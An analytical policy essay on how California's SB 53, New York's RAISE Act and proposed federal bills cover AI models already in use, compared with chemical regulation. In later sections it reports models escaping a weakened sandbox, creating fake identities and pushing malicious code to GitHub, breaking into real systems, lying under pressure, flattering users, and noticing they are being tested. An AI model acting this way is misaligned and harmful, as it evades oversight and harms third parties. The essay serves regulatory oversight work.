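California and New York have passed AI safety laws without a cutoff date like the EU's, so neither state exempts a model because it was released before the law. But both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models were that large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about a fifth of that amount. The threshold therefore excludes most older models, along with newer, smaller ones that may be just as capable.

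California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no federal equivalent.

### Which models and developers the laws cover

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more compute than the threshold. That compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By the usual estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

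Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to these large companies.

New York's tests at first differed from California's. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 also required a model's training compute to cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it defined large developers by compute. An amendment the governor signed in March 2026 adopted California's definitions. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

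Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Neither law covers an old hiring tool that ranks women too low, whatever the tool's size.

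### Which duties apply to models already in use

The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, whose text is in a bill from the New York State Assembly (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Does it reach models already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | At release | At release | Only after a substantial modification |
| Safety framework | Large ones | Review every year | Review every year | Yes |
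| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Yes, if the company still uses the model itself |
| Disclosure statement | Large ones | None | Renew every two years | Yes, but it mostly describes the company |

The transparency report required by SB 53 contains most of what an outsider would want to know about a model. Small frontier developers have to list only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A frontier model released before the law took effect in January 2026 needs no report unless its developer releases a "substantially modified" version. Each large developer explains in its own framework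 how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The European Commission has at least published a rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

The safety framework describes how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It has to cover all of the company's frontier models, including old ones, and the company has to follow it. If a company promises to retest its models every six months and doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But a company can also choose not to promise any retests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks, without meeting any particular standard. Under SB 53, a company is expected to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.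 The law does not require another review two years later, when users may have found ways to make the model do much more.

SB 53's incident reporting rules cover older frontier models, but most of the incidents listed involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk. Suppose a company tests a two-year-old frontier model and finds that it can now help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, so this is not an incident, and the company would not generally have to report it. Section 8(e) of TSCA is stricter because it requires companies to report signs of a substantial risk, though DuPont did not always comply.

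Neither law gives the state power to order a test. EPA could order one under the 1976 version of TSCA, once it had made its findings. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California also has no systematic way to check compliance, and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the text of the law supports its point. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but both laws set penalties only for large frontier developers.

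New York may be able to do more about older models without new legislation. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements. The act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts, but the office decides what else goes in it. The office could presumably require a list of every frontier model still in use, like the TSCA Inventory, along with the date each was last evaluated.

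California may also tighten its rules. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

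### What the federal government has changed

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. President Trump has tried to weaken them by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps:

- An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
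- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. But federal pressure may have had some effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

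Members of Congress have also proposed federal rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft came days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews do not cover models already released.

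In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and the House sent it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). BillTrack50's summary describes two provisions that could reach existing models. The largest developers would need continuing assessments by licensed outside organizations, which would check whether the developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This is a sensible rule for an emergency, but the government would need good evidence about the model beforehand.

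The bill would also bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States might then be unable to require developers to retest older models. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, which is called floor preemption. Democrats will control the House from January, so this version has a better chance there than it did in July, though Trump could still veto it.

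### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate training compute, but not a model's abilities, before training starts. Other experts can also estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

Compute was also a fairly good guide to ability when lawmakers chose it, because models trained with more compute generally performed better. A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost so much that only a handful of companies could pay for it. The law could therefore cover the most capable models without requiring university laboratories to hire compliance staff. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

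But as developers learn to train models more efficiently, they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* mostly praises SB 53 but warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that match older ones with less compute, while still catching old and inefficient ones. Reason, a libertarian group, sees the coverage of old models as a flaw, but it is arguably an advantage when people still use those models. SB 53 will still cover a frontier model trained in 2025 even if newer models far surpass it, whereas under the EU's AI Act its provider could argue that it is no longer among the most advanced.

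### How capable models fall below the threshold

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, about 750 times less.

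These figures measure what it costs to run a finished model, so they do not show that the training compute for a given ability falls 13-fold a year. Running costs can fall with no change in training compute when chips get cheaper, better software lets each chip serve more users, or companies accept lower profits. Developers sometimes even use more training compute to lower running costs, by training a small model on far more text than it would otherwise need.

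Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves are lower. Reason writes that the compute needed to achieve the same result often halves every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that it halves about every eight months. Both estimates rest on older data, and the current rate could well be higher.

As an example, suppose that a company releases a model with one trillion parameters in January 2026, after training it on 50 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. The table shows how much compute another developer would later need to match it:

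| Months after release | If compute halves every 16 months | If compute halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.38 × 10²⁶ |
| 32 | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | 0.19 × 10²⁶ |

At the faster rate, a startup could match the model by May 2027 with 250 billion parameters and the same amount of text, which would take 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At the slower rate, it could do so about 16 months later. The original company would still have to include its old model in its safety framework and report incidents, but the startup would have no duties under either law if it had never trained a larger model.

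Two models with the same average score may not be equally dangerous. Smaller models tend to remember fewer obscure facts, and such facts may matter more for making a pathogen than for finding a software bug. So the threshold probably becomes less useful faster for some risks than for others.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate answers written by a large one, a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its much larger R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Training the existing model that DeepSeek adapted had taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5 percent of the California threshold, and distillation added very few more.

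New York's 2025 bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's, which does not mention distillation. The state now counts the compute a developer uses to train the small model, but apparently not the compute used to train the large one.

A model can also get better results by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and picking the best answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 250-billion-parameter model uses about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens and 100 times as many to write 50,000. SB 53 counts the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the compute the model uses to answer. This matters particularly for older models, because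 a user can give a model more time or better software years after its release, without further training. The developer would probably not have to publish a new report, since nobody has modified the model.

Changes made by other people can also fall outside the law. A frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or plans to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A person who downloads an open-weight frontier model and trains away its refusals might use a tiny fraction of that amount, and so would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

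Some critics also worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the compute or revenue limit, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. This seems less likely for the leading companies, because their duties under SB 53 are fairly light and a company that trained a weaker model to avoid them would risk losing far more to competitors than it could save. Ordinary gains in efficiency will probably bring many more models below the threshold than deliberate avoidance.

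### Whether updates or exemptions for small companies solve the problem

Supporters of thresholds can reply that lawmakers can update them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. EPA's difficulties with test rules suggest that a multi-step process like this can be slow.

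The yearly review is also poorly suited to older models because, under SB 53, its purpose is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development. If leading developers start to train with ten times as much compute, the department might well recommend a threshold of 10²⁷. Under that threshold, the law would no longer cover the one-trillion-parameter model in the example, although the model would be no safer than before. A lower threshold would cover more old and small models, but also a growing number of weak ones, since training costs keep falling. A capability test could distinguish the weak models from the more capable ones, but someone would have to run it on models that the law does not yet cover.

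The California legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but does not require it.

Small companies have a good case for relief. A company with ten employees cannot maintain a detailed safety framework as easily as Google can, and strict rules for everyone would protect the largest companies from competition. California gives smaller frontier developers only the basic duties. The June 2026 draft in Congress went further and counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had a minimum revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company below that minimum would have had no duties as a frontier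 developer, whatever models it had trained.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company backed by investors can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it sells anything, and it can release an open-weight model for free. The EU requires less data on chemicals sold in small quantities, but is stricter about the most hazardous ones. An AI law could likewise ask small developers for one inexpensive set of tests instead of a full framework. The revenue test is still useful for existing models, because starting the year after a frontier developer's revenue passes $500 million, its framework has to cover the frontier models it released earlier.

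### Whether the law should cover companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should cover a company mainly because of characteristics of the company itself, such as very large spending on AI research and development, rather than because it trained one model above a threshold. They argue that many of the risks depend on how the whole company works, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally. The approach also works better as technology changes, because a company that spends billions of dollars on AI stays under the law even if its best new model needs less training compute.

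SB 53 already bases coverage partly on the company, since its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. But a company must also train a model above the compute threshold to qualify, and the framework covers only models above that threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, describes which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices California still has to make in carrying it out.

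Regulating companies would not automatically cover their existing models. Suppose a large developer still offers ten models, two above the threshold and eight older or smaller ones. If the company's duties applied only to new releases, the law would require nothing for any of the ten. Applying them to every general-purpose model the company offers would cover all ten, and no one would have to decide which are dangerous enough to include. SB 53's whistleblower rules already take this broader approach, protecting safety employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, whatever their size. Lawmakers could extend the framework and incident duties in the same way.

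This would probably be the simplest way to cover most of the older models still in use, because a few large companies run many of the most popular ones. These companies could also afford the work, and they can still change or withdraw a hosted model if a test goes badly. It would not cover the startup in the example, whose new model matches an old one above the threshold, unless the startup also spent enough to qualify. It also wouldn't help much with an open-weight model whose developer has closed or never became large. For those models, a state would need a rule that depends on the model itself, or on the companies that host it and offer it to the public.

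## Are AI models already in use like untested chemicals?

Hosted models from the largest AI companies resemble untested chemicals only loosely. They usually stay available for a year or two, their developers can withdraw them, and most had some testing before release. Open-weight models are closer to the chemicals on the TSCA Inventory, because they can stay in use indefinitely and there are far too many to test one by one. Unlike a molecule, whose toxicity is fixed, both kinds of model can become more capable after release.

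| | Existing chemicals | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Often decades | Usually one to two and a half years | No limit |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | It can stop production but not recover what has escaped | Yes, at once | No |
| Does the hazard itself change? | No, though exposure does | Yes | Yes, and anyone can retrain the model |
| Number | About 42,000 active in the US | Dozens from the leading companies | Millions, mostly variants |
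| Time for a thorough test | Up to two years or more | Days or weeks | Days or weeks |
| Testing before release | Little or none for most | Usually some | From extensive to none |

### Who compares AI with chemicals

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the comparison at length. It warns that evidence collected inside AI companies might stay private for years, as DuPont's early evidence about PFAS did. It also mentions that law professor Jonathan Zittrain has compared AI to asbestos because both are useful, hidden in many products and hard to remove if something goes wrong.

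The essay's most useful point may be that some AI harms build up from many small exposures, as chemical harms do. If a hiring tool gave men a 10 percent chance of an interview and equally qualified women a 9 percent chance, no applicant could notice the difference, but 10,000 of every million women who applied would lose an interview. A tester would need about 13,500 applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. A toxicologist with 50 rats per group could not find such a small effect, but a software tester can write 27,000 fictional applications and run them all through the tool. Small harms should therefore be much easier to find in AI than in chemicals, if somebody looks for them.

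An earlier thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, is based on REACH instead. It proposes that companies register AI systems for certain uses, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, test them by agreed methods and share the costs. The author admits that cost-sharing suits only systems with similar data needs. This is a serious limit, because companies could share a file under REACH only when they sold the same substance, and competing AI developers sell different models. Sharing would make more sense for an open-weight model that several companies host.

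The forever-chemicals essay also gives reasons the comparison might mislead. The number of chemicals is reasonably finite, while the number of AI models keeps growing, and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Many AI systems also produce text and images, so restricting them raises questions about free expression that restricting a solvent does not. These are good objections to copying chemical law wholesale but weaker objections to testing, since a government can require a test without restricting what a model may write.

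### How long hosted models stay in use

Some chemicals from the first TSCA Inventory are still on sale almost 50 years later. AI companies retire hosted models much sooner, partly because old models take up computers that new ones need. The table gives examples from OpenAI's list of shutdowns, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and two sets of records from Google. The starting dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from their version names.

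| Model | Company | From | Until | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | OpenAI | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | Google | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 12 |
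| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 |

Under the old TSCA, EPA could take three to five years to order a test. A regulator that slow would not have ordered a test of any of these models before it went out of use.

The schedules also make the EU's August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models less useful. Anthropic's own platforms no longer offer any of its models released before the August 2025 cutoff. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 by the middle of January 2027. Google stopped serving Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, although the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available. These companies will therefore probably retire most of their hosted models from before the cutoff without having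 to bring them into compliance, and the deadline will matter mainly for open-weight models.

That outcome might be acceptable for models with only a few months of use left, since testing could prevent only the harm they might do in those months. It is harder to defend for the whole two years, because a popular model can affect many people in that time.

Retiring a model also doesn't always end its use. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated computers to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Other companies' cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again. A regulator could treat preservation as an advantage, because the developer could still test a preserved model if a problem came to light later. But someone should also check an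 old model before it is made available again.

Google often sends requests for an old model to its successor instead of rejecting them. It did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it. A company whose hiring tool relied on that model would have had a different model ranking its applicants on October 8, even if the company had changed nothing. Users may still think of such a tool as an existing product, although the model making its decisions is new.

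### How quickly a company can withdraw a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone but blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. Both were available again three weeks later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

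Export controls are an imprecise tool for this purpose, and customers inside the United States lost access too. Still, the case shows how much easier it is to remove a hosted model than a chemical. EPA spent ten years on its first asbestos ban, and even a successful ban would have left asbestos in buildings. When a provider turns off a hosted model, only someone who has stolen the weights can still use it.

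Developers can't switch off models that people have already downloaded. Google released the language model BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2025 people and automated systems were still downloading both from Hugging Face millions of times a month. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, because software may download the same file repeatedly, but they do show that companies have built these models into systems that still run. BERT and GPT-2 are too weak to be very dangerous, but much more capable models could also stay in use for years after their release.

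### Whether a model's risks change after release

PFOA was as toxic in 1951 as in 2001, but over that time more people came to have it in their water and scientists learned more about it. An AI model's risks can grow in both ways, and its abilities, unlike PFOA's toxicity, can also grow.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, writing better prompts, having it choose the best of several answers, and training it a little more. For each method, they estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same gain. Most methods improved models as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Any additional training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original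 training. These figures describe an earlier generation of models. Developers now build many of the same methods into their models before release, so the gains left for users to find may be smaller.

They have not disappeared, though. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model that DeepSeek had adapted. The researchers trained it on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a US mathematics competition. It solved 15 after training, and 17 with the extra reasoning.

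This training used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into the original model, far below the one-third that the European Commission uses as a rule of thumb for a significant modification. Better results in a mathematics competition do not make a model dangerous, but nothing about the method limits it to mathematics.

Providers also add abilities to hosted models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, and five weeks later it added a tool that lets the model operate web browsers, phones and desktop computers. Outside developers could probably have built something similar at release. But an evaluator who tested the model as Google sold it in May would not have seen how it behaved when controlling a computer.

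A test at release therefore gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model came out. METR chose these tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one without more hard tasks. It concluded, partly from other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

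Exposure matters for AI as well. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a particular output, such as a repair for a security flaw. EPA draws a similar distinction when it lets a factory use a solvent in closed equipment but bans it in paint remover. Wider access also increases exposure, so a model that was safe enough for a few approved organizations may need another review before its developer opens it to everyone, just as a chemical made in small amounts may need more tests when production grows.

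### Whether newer models are riskier

Regulators who can test only a few models would naturally start with the newest, because these tend to be the most capable. METR judged Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, substantially better than the previous version on tasks with checkable results. In a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, while Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws. A model that is better at finding flaws is also more useful to a criminal who gets access to it.

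But more capable models do not always behave worse. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and measured how often each used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the older Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

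Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are both still available. Anthropic will not retire Mythos 5 before June 9, 2027, or Mythos 5.2 before November 9, 2027. A law that applied only to models released after October 1, 2026 would have covered Mythos 5.2 and exempted Mythos 5, the model with the worse result.

Few organizations have access to either Mythos model, but Fable 5 is also still available, and any customer can use it. Anthropic expected Fable 5's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) to be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. Fable 5's additional safeguards are aimed mainly at dangerous requests from users, so they may do little about a model that leaves its sandbox while working on a harmless request.

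These percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the sandbox was deliberately made easy to leave. Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory, but a thirteenfold difference is large enough that much of it is probably real.

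A model's total risk depends on how much people use it as well as how it behaves. At these rates, Mythos 5 would leave a weak sandbox 390 times in 1,000 tasks, while Mythos 5.2 would take about 12,600 tasks to do so 390 times. If customers gave the new model 20 times as much work, it would cause more incidents than the old one. It might also do more damage each time, because it is more capable. These are reasons to test the new model first, but the old one behaves so much worse that it would be a mistake to assume it needs no test.

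Behavior does not improve steadily with each release, either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released between these two models, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often asserted something it knew to be false when instructed to. A regulator cannot infer how well a model behaves from its age, just as EPA could not infer a chemical's toxicity from the year it went on sale.

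Customers do not always abandon an older model that behaves worse. Many users fought to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI planned to retire it. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to flattering its users and reinforcing their delusions, and that their attachment to it was itself a sign of the problem. This is one person's opinion, and many of those users simply liked the model. But if a fault makes a model more appealing, competition from newer models may not remove it. A toxic chemical, by contrast, usually stays on the market because it is cheap or works well and its buyers do not bear the harm.

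### How many models there are to test

The leading companies offer few enough models for a regulator to test all of them. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models that customers could still use, including two it plans to retire. Three of the 18 are Fable models that share an underlying model with a Mythos version, so a regulator would have 15 different models to test.

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to evaluate it. At that rate, one team could test all 15 models in 150 business days. A full evaluation would take longer, because METR looked mainly at the model's ability to do AI research and relied heavily on information from Anthropic. If a full evaluation covered five kinds of risk at ten days each, testing all 15 models would take one team 750 business days, or five teams about seven months. By comparison, EPA has finished evaluating only 15 existing chemicals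 in nearly ten years.

One test can also cover a very large number of copies, because computers that run the same weights with the same software and settings will give much the same range of answers. But the settings matter too, so testing only the weights that Fable and Mythos share would show nothing about how well Fable's safeguards block a dangerous request.

Open-weight models are too numerous for one team to test individually. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, many of them modified versions of others. At ten business days each, one team would need more than 74,000 years to test them all. That is about ten times as long as EPA would need to evaluate every active chemical at its minimum pace.

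As with chemicals, most of these models would not need a full test. Many are small, do one narrow job, or have hardly any users. A regulator could test the popular original models thoroughly and their descendants lightly, as in read-across between similar chemicals. German reviewers often had trouble judging read-across under REACH. It would probably be even less reliable for AI, because a little extra training can change a model a great deal, as in the s1 experiment. Laufer and colleagues found that the descriptions published with models tend to get shorter with each round of modification, so a tester may not know what has changed.

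### How much testing existing models have had

The leading AI models have had much more testing than most of the chemicals on the TSCA Inventory. Before Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, filled in a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR published a summary of its conclusions. METR was not paid for the evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

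The direct comparison with untested chemicals is therefore misleading for such models. They are more like the old drugs that the FDA re-examined in the 1960s, which companies had tested for one purpose but not for everything that mattered. A developer usually chooses its own tests, and the forever-chemicals essay points out that outsiders often cannot tell how much the result depended on that choice. The essay recommends a principle from a 1983 National Research Council report on chemicals and other hazards, which separated the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it. A developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell answers both questions at once.

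Tests before release can also miss serious problems. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or helping them misuse it, as low. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's cybersecurity skills. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that during this test the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a real website where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behavior severe. The July test took place only weeks after the launch, so a regulator that accepted the June assessment as final would already have been relying on outdated information.

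AI developers have a record of what their products did, a source of evidence that chemical companies never had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched old transcripts of its models' work for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside company had built the tests, and a setup error had connected the models to the internet although their instructions said they were in a simulation.

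Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

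Nobody could search 50 years of exposure to a chemical this way. The C8 Science Panel could only estimate people's past exposure to PFOA. But the search of the transcripts depended on Anthropic, which held them, decided what to look for and used its own model to do much of the reading. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it was collecting material to share with METR.

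## What would it take to evaluate models already in use?

To evaluate existing AI models, a regulator would need a list of them, a quick way to choose which to test first, and a rule requiring providers to supply evidence by a deadline or stop offering the model. It would also need enough staff to keep up with new releases, or the number of untested models would never fall. Each of these has a precedent in the laws on chemicals, drugs or pesticides, and most would probably be faster and cheaper for AI. The hardest problems are likely to be the regulator's budget and the models that people have already downloaded.

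### A register of models in use

EPA started with the TSCA Inventory, and an AI regulator would also need to start with a list. For decades the Inventory did not show which chemicals companies still made, and many people mistook a listing for approval. An AI register could avoid both problems if each entry expired after a year unless the provider renewed it, and if the law said that an entry gave no right to keep offering the model.

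Unlike a chemical, which has one structure, the same model can be offered in several forms, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The register would therefore need one entry for the underlying weights and another for each version that customers can use. Each version's entry would list its safeguards, tools, approximate number of users, last evaluation and planned retirement date. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, concluded in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that documentation of base models is the minimum anyone needs to evaluate the products built on them. It also found that outsiders can hardly work out which companies are involved in AI development unless regulation requires disclosure.

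No register could usefully include all of the nearly two million models on Hugging Face. A law might require registration only when a model has, say, 100,000 monthly users on one service, or when a company uses it for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. If the developer of an open-weight model had shut down, the company hosting the model would register it instead.

The register should probably include some unreleased models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release is no longer the important stage for preventing harm, because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

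### A quick sort by capability, reach and access

Canada sorted 23,000 chemicals by asking a few simple questions about each. An AI regulator could ask how good a model is at dangerous tasks, how many people it reaches, and whether its provider can still control it. It should also ask when the provider plans to retire the model, which had no equivalent for most chemicals. These invented examples show how the answers might combine:

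| Dangerous abilities | Monthly users | Access | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 million | Hosted for another 18 months | Full evaluation immediately |
| Strong | 200,000 | Open weights | Full evaluation immediately |
| Strong | 2 million | Hosted for another two months | Stricter filters until it retires |
| Weak | 30 million | Hosted for another 18 months | Tests for everyday harms, such as biased or false advice |
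| Weak | 5,000 | Open weights | No further tests this year |

Cheap tests can cover much of the evaluation of models already in use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a procedure called Flash-HELM, which runs cheap tests on every model and saves the expensive ones for the models that score highest. On tests with fixed questions, researchers could use 100 to 200 times less computing power and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, the best method the article describes cut costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

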